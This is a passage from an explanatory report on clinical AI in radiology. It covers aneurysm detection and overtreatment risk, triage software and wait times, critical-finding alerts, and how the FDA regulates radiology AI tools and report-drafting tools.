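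Some surgeons may rely on the report without looking at the scan. In the Johns Hopkins access logs, orthopaedists opened only the report for more than half of studies. Those logs covered all kinds of studies, and surgeons presumably look at the scan more often before an operation. But a hospital that counts the surgeon's review as a safeguard should check whether it happens. It should also check whether the surgeon looks at the scan before or after reading the report, because a surgeon who has just read "left" may look only at the left side.

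In the operating theatre, the team uses the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist to confirm the patient's identity, the procedure and the site of the incision, and to check whether essential images are on display. This works well if someone has marked the wrong leg despite correct paperwork. But the consent form, the theatre booking and the mark on the skin may all come from the same report. If that report names the wrong kidney, all three will repeat the error, and the team can complete every item correctly and still remove a healthy kidney.

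Displaying the images helps only if somebody uses them to find the tumour and confirm its side. In spinal surgery, the team usually takes an X-ray during the operation to confirm the level. The X-ray shows whether the surgeon has reached L4/5 by the surgeon's own count, but not whether the radiologist meant the same disc, so the team also has to compare it with the earlier scan.

### An incidental finding: brain aneurysms

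Some patients reach a surgeon because a scan showed something nobody was looking for, such as a brain aneurysm, which is a weak, bulging spot in an artery. Many aneurysms never cause symptoms, but one that bursts bleeds around the brain and is often fatal.

Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes a study of Aidoc's software for finding brain aneurysms, which researchers at Northwell published in September 2026. The software analysed 3,856 CT angiograms, scans that use injected dye to show the arteries. Radiologists read the same scans as usual, without seeing the software's results. The software found 84.6% of the aneurysms and the radiologists found 71.8%. But when the radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the software.

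Of the findings that only the AI reported, 55 were aneurysms and 46 were false alarms, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection*. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the AI missed. The other figures in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Who reported an aneurysm | Real aneurysms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 110 | 0 |
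| AI only | 55 | 46 |
| Radiologist only | 30 | 11 |

The 55 extra aneurysms increase the radiologists' total of 140 by 39%, a large gain. However, if the AI marks an aneurysm where the radiologist saw nothing, the radiologist should trust the alert less than the 78.2% suggests, because the chance that it is real is 55 in 101, or about 54%. The total of 195 aneurysms also leaves out any that both the radiologists and the AI missed, probably because nobody looked for them, so the true sensitivities may be lower.

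Among inpatients, the AI found 18 extra aneurysms and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients, O'Sullivan reports, it found only four extra aneurysms and raised more than four false alarms. The same software could therefore be a useful safety net for a hospital's inpatients but mostly cause unnecessary worry among its outpatients.

A larger study at Stony Brook University, with different software, had similar results. Among 11,694 CT angiograms, the software found 150 aneurysms that were not in the original reports and missed 63 that radiologists had found, according to AuntMinnie's *AANS*. The radiologists or the software flagged 1,206 scans, and clinical review confirmed an aneurysm in 524 of them.

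These programs mark images and don't write reports, but a drafting product such as Presto could turn each alert into a sentence for the radiologist to keep or delete.

Mueller, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Worthwhile or Not?*, show how much depends on that decision. They ran aneurysm software on 1,761 routine brain MRI scans in Munich, nearly all of which doctors had ordered for other reasons. The original reports had left out about nine in ten of the suspicious findings. The software raised an alert on 22% of the scans, and specialists then looked at the images and decided which patients needed anything further. For every 1,000 scans, that works out at roughly:

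- 220 scans with an alert
- 45 patients who need further imaging
- 4 or 5 patients with an aneurysm that might need treatment

In the group whose scans general radiologists had reported, the specialists rejected 79% of the AI's marks, and more than a third of all the marks weren't on an artery. If radiologists had left those marks in their reports, neurosurgeons would probably have dismissed most of them later. By then, the patients would have spent weeks worrying about a brain aneurysm, and some might have had a catheter angiogram, which involves threading a tube into the arteries and carries a small risk of stroke.

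### Should anyone treat the extra aneurysms?

A real aneurysm doesn't always need treatment. Most of the aneurysms that only the AI found at Northwell were small, and small aneurysms seldom burst. In *The natural history of untreated small (< 5 mm) intracranial aneurysms*, Rosi, Sekula and colleagues (2026) followed 113 patients in São Paulo for five years. None of the aneurysms burst, and those that grew, in 12 patients, stayed smaller than 5 mm. With so few patients, the true risk of rupture could be as high as 0.65% a year. The study also included only people who completed the follow-up, so it could have left out someone who died of a rupture.

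Treating small aneurysms carries risks. *Safety, efficacy, and angiographic outcomes of endovascular coiling* (Ashouri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) covers 116 patients who had an aneurysm of 3 mm or less filled with metal coils. For 78%, the aneurysm was an incidental finding. One aneurysm burst during the procedure and two patients had clots, although the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether the clots caused symptoms. Results were worse in a series from Serbia and Montenegro, *Prevalence of Risk Factors in Patients with Postprocedural Ischemic Lesions after Coiling*. Of 66 patients with unruptured aneurysms smaller than 4 mm, five had minor neurological problems after treatment and two had major ones.

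A rough calculation puts these risks side by side. Ashouri and colleagues cite rupture rates of 0.1% and 0.36% a year for small aneurysms in two large studies. *The rupture of smaller counterpart aneurysms in patients with multiple intracranial aneurysms* gives the risk of serious complications or death from treatment as 1% to 4%. If those figures applied to all 55 extra aneurysms at Northwell:

| Choice for all 55 patients | Expected serious events |
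|---|---|
| Leave alone for 5 years | 0.3 to 1 rupture |
| Leave alone for 40 years | 2 to 7 ruptures |
| Treat now | 0.6 to 2.2 serious complications |

Treatment doesn't look worth the risk for a patient of 80, but it could be for a patient of 35. Shape, location, smoking and family history also matter, and there is growing evidence that small aneurysms are not always harmless. The calculation also assumes that the rupture rate stays constant for 40 years, which nobody has shown. But it shows why a draft shouldn't go straight from "3 mm aneurysm" to recommending treatment.

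Monitoring an aneurysm can also lead to surgery, because growth is a reason to treat. One clinician told Diagnostic Imaging that the program Rapid Aneurysm was finding growth the clinician couldn't see. Some of that growth may be real, but Rosi and colleagues caution that a 1 mm change is close to the limit of what even a catheter angiogram can measure in very small aneurysms.

### Does AI change how many people have biopsies or operations?

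There is little evidence on how many extra operations result from using AI. The Northwell study couldn't measure this because the radiologists worked without the AI's results. The Munich study estimated how much extra imaging would follow, but not how many extra operations.

A randomised trial listed on the website Syfrah could help. It began in May 2024 and aims to include 6,450 patients. Each patient's CT angiogram goes to either real AI or a sham version, and neither the patients nor the radiologists know which. The main outcomes are sensitivity and specificity, and patients' health is a secondary one. If aneurysms are as common in the trial as at Northwell, only about 160 patients in each group will have one, which is far too few to show whether finding more small aneurysms prevents ruptures.

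AI could also reduce invasive testing. In October 2026, DeepHealth announced findings that its prostate MRI software could help doctors decide which men need a biopsy, especially when the MRI is uncertain, according to Imaging Technology News' *MRI Study Shows AI Could Help Avoid Prostate Biopsies* (2026). This use is sensible because many men with an uncertain MRI don't have a dangerous cancer. But DeepHealth sells the software, and a trial that counted both the biopsies avoided and the cancers missed as a result would provide better evidence.

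### Describing a finding and recommending what to do

A report can contain both a finding, such as "There is a 3 mm aneurysm of the left middle cerebral artery", and a recommendation, such as "Refer to neurosurgery for treatment". The radiologist can check the finding on the scan by confirming that the bulge is real, that it is on the left and that it measures 3 mm. The scan alone is not enough to check the recommendation, which also depends on the patient's age, symptoms, other illnesses and earlier scans, and on whether the patient would accept an operation.

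A draft can be right about the finding but wrong about what should follow. In one breast-imaging simulation, residents chose the right grade but accepted the AI's wrong recommendation for the next step. Before signing a recommendation, the radiologist should read the clinical request and relevant history, check which guideline or threshold applies, and decide how urgent the referral is. If that information is missing, recommending a specialist's opinion is safer than recommending a particular treatment. In most cases, a draft should not state that "surgery is indicated", because that decision belongs to the surgeon and the patient.

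Leaving out a recommendation can be just as harmful. Suppose a patient is scanned for kidney stones, and the draft correctly describes a 57 mm aortic aneurysm in the findings but mentions only the stones in the impression. A doctor who reads only the impression, as 17% of the French physicians did, will treat the stones and send the patient home. The radiologist should add the aneurysm to the impression, recommend prompt referral to a vascular surgeon and make sure the doctor who ordered the scan knows about it.

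## How can a finding be checked when a patient may need critical care within minutes?

A surgeon planning an operation can usually wait an hour for a radiologist to recheck a scan, but some patients need treatment sooner. A tension pneumothorax can kill within minutes. A bleed inside the skull can keep growing while the scan waits in a queue. A pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, kills about 30% of untreated patients, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026).

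Treating a patient for the wrong condition is dangerous too. A chest drain can injure a healthy lung. Doctors treat lung clots with anticoagulants, which stop blood from clotting but make bleeding in the brain worse. A patient given these drugs because of a false report of a clot can bleed seriously. Doctors can also be led to stop anticoagulants that a patient needs if a report wrongly describes a bleed.

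Doctors don't always need the report to start treatment. If a patient is collapsing with clear signs of a tension pneumothorax, they treat it without waiting for an X-ray. They also often start anticoagulants before the scan if they strongly suspect a clot. Fast reporting therefore matters most when nobody suspected the emergency, and in those cases the radiologist is unlikely to get a call asking for the result.

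### How triage software reorders the queue

Without triage software, radiologists generally read scans in order of arrival, apart from those a doctor has marked as urgent or phoned about. When triage software finds one of the emergencies it is designed to detect, it moves the scan up the worklist, shows the radiologist a pop-up message, or both.

Suppose six head CT scans are waiting for one radiologist, who takes ten minutes to read each. Two of them show a brain haemorrhage. The software flags one haemorrhage, misses the other and raises one false alarm:

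| Scan, in order of arrival | Flagged? | Wait without triage | Wait with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing urgent | No | 0 min | 20 min |
| 2. Haemorrhage | No (missed) | 10 min | 30 min |
| 3. Nothing urgent | No | 20 min | 40 min |
| 4. Nothing urgent | Yes (false alarm) | 30 min | 0 min |
| 5. Nothing urgent | No | 40 min | 50 min |
| 6. Haemorrhage | Yes | 50 min | 10 min |

The patient whose haemorrhage the software flagged waits 40 minutes less, and the patient whose haemorrhage it missed waits 20 minutes more. The average wait is 25 minutes with or without the software, because it changes the order in which the radiologist reads the scans but not how fast. If more flagged scans arrive, the patient with the missed haemorrhage will wait even longer.

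Scan 2 could also show an emergency that the software isn't designed to detect. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA, which has cleared more than 87 triage products, modelled this problem in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025). In one simulation, a single radiologist read brain scans with two programs, one for detecting blocked large arteries and one for detecting subdural bleeding, which collects between the brain and the skull. Waits fell for patients with those conditions, but patients with subarachnoid bleeding, the kind that follows a burst aneurysm, waited much longer because neither program was designed to detect it.

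False alarms also delay other patients. In a simpler simulation, triage software checked only the scans for blocked arteries, and the radiologist was busy about 80% of the time. Making the software more sensitive helped until it raised false alarms on about 20% of the scans without a blockage. Beyond that point, false alarms filled the front of the queue. The time saved for patients with blocked arteries shrank, and the average delay for patients with subdural bleeding rose from less than 15 minutes to about 50.

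A hospital with several AI programs can treat all flags equally or rank them by urgency. In Mastrianni and colleagues' model, ranking shortened waits for the most urgent condition but lengthened them for the others, compared with treating flags equally. They had no hospital data to test these results, so a department should measure its own waits, including those for emergencies its software doesn't cover.

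### Flagging an unexpected pneumothorax

At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues also used their AI drafts for triage. The drafts describe how severe a finding is and whether it is new, so the system could look for pneumothoraxes that needed immediate attention. It was designed to ignore small, harmless ones and patients who had recently had chest surgery, whose doctors would expect some trapped air. The system ran from 5 February to 24 April 2024 without showing clinicians its alerts.

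The system screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78, or about one a day across 12 hospitals. The radiologists' final reports confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of the 78 (72%). The researchers reviewed all the reports and found 33 cases that met their criteria and had led a radiologist to contact the clinical team. The system had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be from about 54% to 87%.

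The 99.9% specificity is less impressive than it looks, because almost none of the X-rays showed an unexpected pneumothorax and a system that never raised an alert would have had a specificity of 100%. The alerts' 72% accuracy is more useful to a hospital deciding whether its staff could tolerate them.

Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain". These were probably less dangerous than the others, but a radiologist had still thought each was worth a call. The AI drafts for these patients stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. A radiologist who started from one of those drafts would have had to overrule that reassuring statement with no alert that anything was wrong.

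Alerts were available a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists contacted the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. The radiologists' time includes opening the X-ray, reading it and reaching a clinician. Somebody would still have to do all of that after an alert, unless the hospital let the software contact the team directly, so the system would not necessarily have saved 24 minutes.

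### Does a faster alert lead to faster treatment?

Several studies of whether triage software gets reports finished sooner have had mixed results. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,252 CT scans for suspected lung clots at the University of Chicago. A Yale team studied 484 emergency patients with more serious clots, according to AuntMinnie. Enesco's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a prospective study of brain haemorrhage by Savage and colleagues. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the LungIMPACT trial, which randomly switched AI prioritisation on or off each day for 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors.

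| Study | Time to report without AI | Time to report with AI | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, lung clots, working hours | 69 min | 47 min | Yes |
| Chicago, lung clots, nights and weekends | 45 min | 42 min | No |
| Yale, lung clots | Just over 1 hour | Just over 1 hour | No |
| Savage, brain haemorrhage | 147 min | 150 min | No |
| LungIMPACT, chest X-rays | 47 hours | 34 hours | Yes |

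Thompson and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the mixed results, which is that moving a scan to the front saves little time if the queue is short. Their model of the Chicago department, with three radiologists on duty, predicted savings close to those observed. It also predicted that adding a fourth radiologist during working hours would nearly eliminate the software's benefit. One weakness of the Chicago data is that the researchers excluded 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because the report was recorded as finished before the scan.

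A faster report doesn't necessarily help the patient. In LungIMPACT, the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritisation, and the time to diagnosis or treatment of lung cancer didn't change significantly. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals didn't have the capacity to arrange the next tests sooner. These patients didn't need emergency care, but a critically ill patient can also get a quick report and then wait for a bed, a specialist or an operating theatre.

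The Yale team found no significant change in time to anticoagulants, time to stronger clot treatments or length of stay. Reports took about half an hour by day and two hours at night, but patients' later lung health was similar. Michelle Li, who presented the study, concluded that report speed probably did not limit patients' recovery. The study compared 2017–2019 with 2020–2022, so the pandemic could have hidden a modest benefit.

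The largest recent improvement in reporting time comes from a Singapore hospital. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, and later reported the same X-rays with an AI-ordered worklist and a drafting tool. The average time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 711 minutes to 42 for the 28 critical X-rays. It also fell from 826 minutes to 88 for the X-rays rated normal, which triage puts last, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new order, such as the drafting tool.

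The evidence is better for stroke when the software messages people directly. Radiology Business' *AI-powered stroke triage software meaningfully reduces treatment times, randomized trial finds* describes a trial with 243 patients at four stroke centres, which switched on the software in random order. The software detected blocked large arteries on CT and worked with a secure messaging system, and patients got treatment sooner. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues cite another study in which the team heard about a blocked artery 22 minutes sooner and began the procedure to reach the clot 23 minutes sooner. Removing such a clot requires a specialist team and a procedure room, so an early warning lets staff start preparing while they wait for confirmation.

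The evidence for other conditions is weaker. In *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team*, software alerted a hospital network's specialist team to lung clots. The number of patients transferred for treatment rose from 36 before the software to 72 in its first year and 75 in its second. Procedures to remove clots through a catheter rose from 10 (28% of transfers) to 18 (25%) and then 28 (37%). More transfers could mean that more patients got the care they needed, or that the alerts led to transfers of patients who would have recovered anyway.

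The *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a hospital where the average stay for patients with a brain haemorrhage fell from 10.9 days to 9.6 after it introduced triage software. This was also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may explain the drop. None of these studies showed that triage software saved lives. *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification* describes a planned NHS study that will compare deaths before and after the introduction of software for lung clots.

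### Finding critical results in a written report

Software can also search the text of a report for critical findings and prompt someone to make a phone call. Talati and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, according to Imaging Technology News' *Report Shows GPT-4 Can Detect, Classify Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025). They used 252 reports from one database and 180 chest X-ray reports from another, and the model had to separate new critical findings from those already known or uncertain. The most effective prompt included five worked examples.

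On the first database's test reports, GPT-4 had a precision of 90.1%, meaning about nine in ten of the findings it flagged were critical. Its recall (sensitivity) was 86.9%, so it missed about 13% of the critical findings.

A 13% miss rate might be acceptable for sorting old reports for research, but here the software would fail to prompt a call for 13 of every 100 patients whose reports mention a critical finding. Those reports would go out through the ordinary channels, and a clinician might not open them for hours. If the AI drafts left out 10 of 100 critical findings and the software recognised 87% of the rest, it would prompt a call for only about 78 patients.

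The harm from the software's misses depends greatly on how the hospital uses it. Suppose radiologists forget to make the call for roughly 2 in every 100 critical findings. If the software is a backup and catches 87% of those, the hospital will miss fewer than 1 in 300 critical findings. If the hospital relies on the software instead of the radiologists, it will miss 13 in 100.

For this job, a hospital should accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, because a radiologist can dismiss an unnecessary prompt in a few seconds. GPT-4 came closer to this balance on the second database, where its recall was 98.3% and its precision 82.6%. Newer models may well do better, but the difference between the two databases shows why a hospital should test any software on its own reports.

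### Who should act on the alert first?

Hospitals can arrange this in three main ways:

| Arrangement | What happens after the AI detects an emergency | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct alert | The treating team gets a message at once | No wait for a radiologist | The team treats a false alarm |
| Urgent read | The scan moves up and a radiologist reads it before anyone tells the team | A person has checked the finding | No radiologist is free |
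| Prepare and confirm | The team gets ready while a radiologist reads the scan within a set time | Preparation and checking happen together | False alarms take staff away from other patients |

The stroke trial is the strongest argument for direct alerts, but they can raise many false alarms. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, the AI alone missed 7 clots and raised 36 false alarms. Radiologists alone missed 17 clots and raised 12 false alarms. Radiologists working with the AI missed 2 and raised 5. A team that acted directly on the AI's results would have prepared to treat 36 patients who had no clot, and a radiologist's check would have prevented most of these errors.

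Doctors and nurses who get many false alarms may stop responding, a problem known as alert fatigue. Staff could easily tolerate one alert a day across 12 hospitals if 72% were correct, but other software could be much less accurate. In LungIMPACT, expert reviewers looked at X-rays where the AI and the radiology report disagreed, and confirmed only 11 of the 458 pneumothoraces that the AI had marked. Staff would be unlikely to keep responding to alerts that were wrong this often, although the software's overall record was probably better because the figure leaves out X-rays where the AI and the report agreed.

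The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows*, a 2026 consultation draft, prefers moving a scan up the worklist for urgent reading when AI detects a possible critical finding. The radiologist can then decide whether to add a critical alert code to the report. This keeps false alarms away from the treating team, but it works only if a radiologist sees the flag and can stop what they are doing, and a small hospital may have nobody reading the worklist at 3 a.m.

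The draft also calls for the AI analysis to be complete before the radiologist starts, and describes a set-up where a scan joins the worklist once the software reports that it has finished. If the software stalls, an urgent scan could be kept off the worklist. A hospital that uses this set-up should release the scan automatically after a few minutes, with a clear notice that the AI has not analysed it.

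For the most urgent conditions, it seems best for the clinical team to prepare for treatment while a radiologist checks the finding, although there is little direct evidence for this. After an alert for a pneumothorax, a nurse could check the patient's breathing and blood pressure, and a doctor could bring the equipment for a chest drain. These steps do little harm if the alert is false. The team wouldn't insert the drain until a radiologist had confirmed the finding, unless the patient's condition made it necessary sooner.

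How long should the team wait? Let p be the probability that the alert is right, D the harm that each minute of delay does to a patient who has the condition, and H the harm of treating a patient who doesn't. If the radiologist's check catches every false alarm, waiting t minutes is worthwhile as long as

t < (1 − p) × H / (p × D)

Suppose an unnecessary chest drain is as harmful as a ten-minute delay for a patient who needs one:

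| Share of alerts that are right | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|
| 72% | 4 minutes |
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 10% | 90 minutes |

These times are illustrative. In a tension pneumothorax, each minute does more harm than the last, so the real limit would be shorter. The bedside examination also changes p. Falling blood pressure and absent breath sounds on one side make the alert much more likely to be right. A comfortable patient with normal oxygen levels can usually wait for the radiologist. The hospital also has to decide what happens when the time runs out. The call should go to a second radiologist or a senior doctor at the bedside, and the team should never treat the radiologist's silence as confirmation.

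### When no alert arrives

In all three arrangements, staff may assume that a scan without an alert is safe. At Northwestern, 9 of the 33 patients with a pneumothorax that met the criteria would have had no alert. Such cases were rare among the 97,573 unflagged X-rays, at about one in 11,000.

The software may also give no alert because it doesn't look for the patient's condition, it failed, or it never received the scan. The Royal College of Radiologists wants AI platforms to send a list of the abnormalities they checked for, with the sensitivity and specificity for each. This would help radiologists who read the list, but the treating team probably won't see it. They need a simpler rule, which is to phone the radiologist if the patient is getting worse, whether or not there was an alert.

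AI can also be less accurate when hospitals depend on it most. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, AI interpreted emergency brain scans about 59 minutes faster than radiologists, but it was less accurate during night shifts.

### Making sure somebody receives the finding

A radiologist who confirms a critical finding still has to tell someone who can treat the patient. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, which is professional guidance, not a legal standard of care, lists pneumothorax, free air in the abdomen and badly misplaced tubes among the findings that may need urgent communication. The radiologist should deliver these results in a way that reasonably ensures the treating clinician receives them in time.

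The guidance recommends that the radiologist, or someone the radiologist has chosen, speak to the clinician by phone or in person. An electronic message is acceptable if the system records that it was delivered and acknowledged. An alert on a doctor's phone doesn't meet this condition by itself, because the doctor may be in theatre or asleep. If the radiologist can't reach the clinician quickly, it may be appropriate to tell the patient directly. The clinician who ordered the scan shares responsibility for finding out the result.

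The radiologist should then document the communication, ideally in the report or the patient's record. The guidance lists the date, time, method and recipient's name as examples of what to include. A useful entry would be "Large right pneumothorax, told Dr Shah by phone at 02:14." This shows the next doctor who knows about the finding and lets the hospital measure how long the message took. An AI draft should leave this entry blank, because it has to come from somebody who knows that the conversation happened or from a system that recorded the acknowledgement.

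The same guidance calls for urgent communication when a final report differs from a preliminary one in a way that could harm the patient. Hospitals should apply this to AI alerts too. In the pulmonary embolism validation study, the AI mistook lymph nodes near the lung for a clot. If such an alert had gone straight to the treating team, the patient might already be receiving anticoagulants by the time a radiologist saw the mistake. The radiologist would need to phone the team at once and record who took the call.

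## What do law and professional standards require now?

Some rules about AI in radiology control which products a company may sell, and others control how carefully a clinician must check a result before acting on it. For staging scans, surgical referrals and emergencies, a hospital mainly needs to know how much checking the rules require, and whether they require more for some clinical decisions than for others. Most laws and standards only classify the software. Those that require a clinician to review the report require the same review for a sprained ankle as for a possible metastasis.

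### How the FDA classifies radiology software

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices only have to meet general rules, while class II devices must also meet special controls, such as particular tests and labels. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Detection, diagnosis and triage software are all in class II, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025). Before selling such a product, the manufacturer normally submits a notification called a 510(k), and the FDA must find the product "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.

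The regulations describe each type of software and what it leaves to clinicians. The table draws on AGORA's *Medical image analyzer* for detection software. Its entries for the other types draw on the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, including *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*.

| Type of software | What it does | What it leaves to clinicians |
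|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks parts of an image that may be abnormal | The radiologist's review, triage and diagnosis |
| Diagnosis of possible cancers | Describes how suspicious a lesion is | All decisions about diagnosis and treatment |
| Combined detection and diagnosis | Finds abnormalities and describes them | A complete review and clinical judgement |
| Triage | Tells clinicians that an urgent scan may be waiting | Reading every scan, because the software can't remove one from the queue |

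The special controls in the eCFR require manufacturers of combined detection and diagnosis software to show that readers perform better with it than without it. Those readers must match the intended users in training, certification and experience. The tests must include enough patients from important subgroups to estimate the software's accuracy in each. On the label, manufacturers must break down the results by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment, and warn about situations in which the software may fail. A hospital that wants to use a cleared program for cancer staging can therefore look up how it did on early and advanced disease.

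But these duties fall on the manufacturer. The FDA mostly regulates products and leaves medical practice to doctors and the states. Under the regulation for combined software, the software doesn't replace a clinician's complete review, but the regulation doesn't define a complete review. A radiologist could read the scan before seeing the software's marks or look only at the marks, and the regulation doesn't require a more thorough review when the patient is about to have part of a lung removed.

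The classification depends on what the product is for, not on its technology. According to Imaging Technology News, the chest X-ray program that the FDA cleared for DeepHealth in September 2026 runs on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Similar models can draft whole reports, but the FDA cleared this program only for detection.

### Harrison.ai's petition to skip the review

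In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt all four types of software from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions. The manufacturer would need an earlier clearance and a plan for monitoring the product after release, and would have to train users and be open about how the product worked. Triage software would require an earlier clearance for triage software, while a clearance for any one of the other three types would be enough for all three. Under this proposal, a company with clearance for a program that marks lung nodules could have started selling one that judges whether breast lesions are cancerous, without the FDA reviewing it first.

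The FDA had 180 days to respond, after which the law would have treated the petition as granted. It denied the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before that deadline. More than 45 comments had arrived by then, most opposing the exemption, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The American College of Radiology's members worried that companies with little regulatory experience would make poor decisions about when the exemption applied, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

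Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes the agency's reasons. An earlier clearance doesn't show that a company will develop its next product well, because data and test methods that suit one task may not suit another. The FDA reviewed all the submissions under one product code over several years and found that it had put every one on hold. Each hold was at least partly due to problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software. The petition also gave the FDA no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan.

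For hospitals, the most important factor the FDA considered in deciding on the exemption was whether users would readily notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone. The petition argued that radiologists would, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA disagreed, because doctors may not learn the patient's true diagnosis until after a wrong result has done harm. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

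A hospital that relies on an ordinary sign-off makes much the same assumption that the FDA rejected, although the FDA was discussing changes in software rather than errors in a single draft. The reader experiments are good evidence for the FDA's position, because wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists who had the images in front of them.

Harrison.ai's reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, argues that if the FDA puts every submission on hold, the agency's evidence standards may be the problem. According to the company, AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region, and patients in rural areas wait longer as a result. The company supports proposals to test software mainly by itself instead of in expensive studies with many readers because, it says, clinicians routinely verify the AI's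 output.

Tests of the software alone can't show whether clinicians catch its mistakes, yet the argument for relying on those tests assumes that they do. The company still has a point that a reader study for each of 100 findings would take years, and that some useful software may never reach patients as a result.

The FDA suggested that manufacturers use predetermined change control plans, which describe future updates in advance so that manufacturers can make them without a new submission each time. A hospital's cleared software may therefore change after installation, so the hospital needs to know which version it is running.

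### Which drafting tools count as devices?

Software that helps clinicians make decisions falls outside the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, the software must:

- not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals
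- work with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines
- support a professional's decision without directing it
- let the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently

A system that drafts a report from a scan fails the first criterion, so it is a device. An impression tool that works only from the radiologist's findings can pass. If such a tool gives one specific diagnostic recommendation, it fails the third criterion. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. The guidance gives this case as an example, provided that a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text.

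| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and gives the one appropriate recommendation, based on guidelines | No enforcement of device rules |
| Does the same, but also measures the tumour on the scan | Regulated as a device |
| Does the same, but bases the recommendation on sources that nobody can verify | Regulated as a device |

Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute expects the updated FDA guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI, because software that analyses images directly is still a device (quoted in Carey, *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*). The American College of Radiology reads the guidance the same way.

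Software that drafts impressions may reach hospitals without FDA review. This lighter treatment makes some sense, because a radiologist has already read the scan. But the impression often contains the recommendation, and a recommendation for surgery, for example, can be wrong even when the findings are right.

Products that combine several programs are harder to classify. Under the guidance, a summary of the output of legally marketed detection software counts as medical information, not as an image. A tool that only puts a cleared program's results into a report template might therefore fall outside the device rules, while one that adds its own interpretation of the scan wouldn't. A hospital should ask the vendor of a tool like Presto which parts of the product have FDA clearance and for what use.

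The guidance does treat some clinical decisions differently from others. In Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, two officials explain that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions can therefore fail the fourth criterion. Two of their examples are close to this report's main cases:

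| Decision | No enforcement of device rules | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Choosing between conservative care and a spine surgeon for chronic pain | Recommending care after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment |
| Risk of death | Estimating risk after a lung transplant to help plan it | Predicting death during surgery or a hospital stay to guide immediate escalation of care |

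This comes closer than the device classes to requiring more oversight for riskier decisions, but only the manufacturer of the escalation software has to do more, by satisfying the FDA's device requirements. The doctor who uses the software has no extra duty to check the result. The distinction also depends on urgency rather than on whether the patient can recover from a mistake. The software behind a referral for chronic back pain is regulated less strictly, even though the referral may end in an irreversible operation.

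### What does a breakthrough designation permit?

No company may sell software that drafts reports from images in the United States until the FDA authorises it. By late June 2026, the agency had authorised none, according to Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*. It has, however, given several such products its Breakthrough Device designation:

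| Product | Designation announced | Status at the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita Chest X-Ray | March 2026 | Not authorised |
| Aidoc's First Read | June 2026 | Investigational use only |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | November 2026 | Investigational use only |

The FDA's breakthrough designation is for devices that could provide more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The manufacturer gets more frequent advice from the FDA and priority review, according to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*. The product must still meet the usual standards for safety and effectiveness. By the end of 2025, the FDA had granted 1,246 designations and authorised 185 of the devices for sale, about 15%. Many of the others are still in development, so they haven't failed, but a hospital shouldn't treat a designation as a sign that clearance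 is near.

A designation can also cover less than the product does. First Read drafts text on chest X-rays in general, but Aidoc (2026) notes that the FDA granted the designation for four life-threatening findings. Cognita's designation covers "multiple critical indications", according to its owner, Mosaic Clinical Technologies (2026). These designations may not cover a draft's sentence about a lung nodule or an old fracture.

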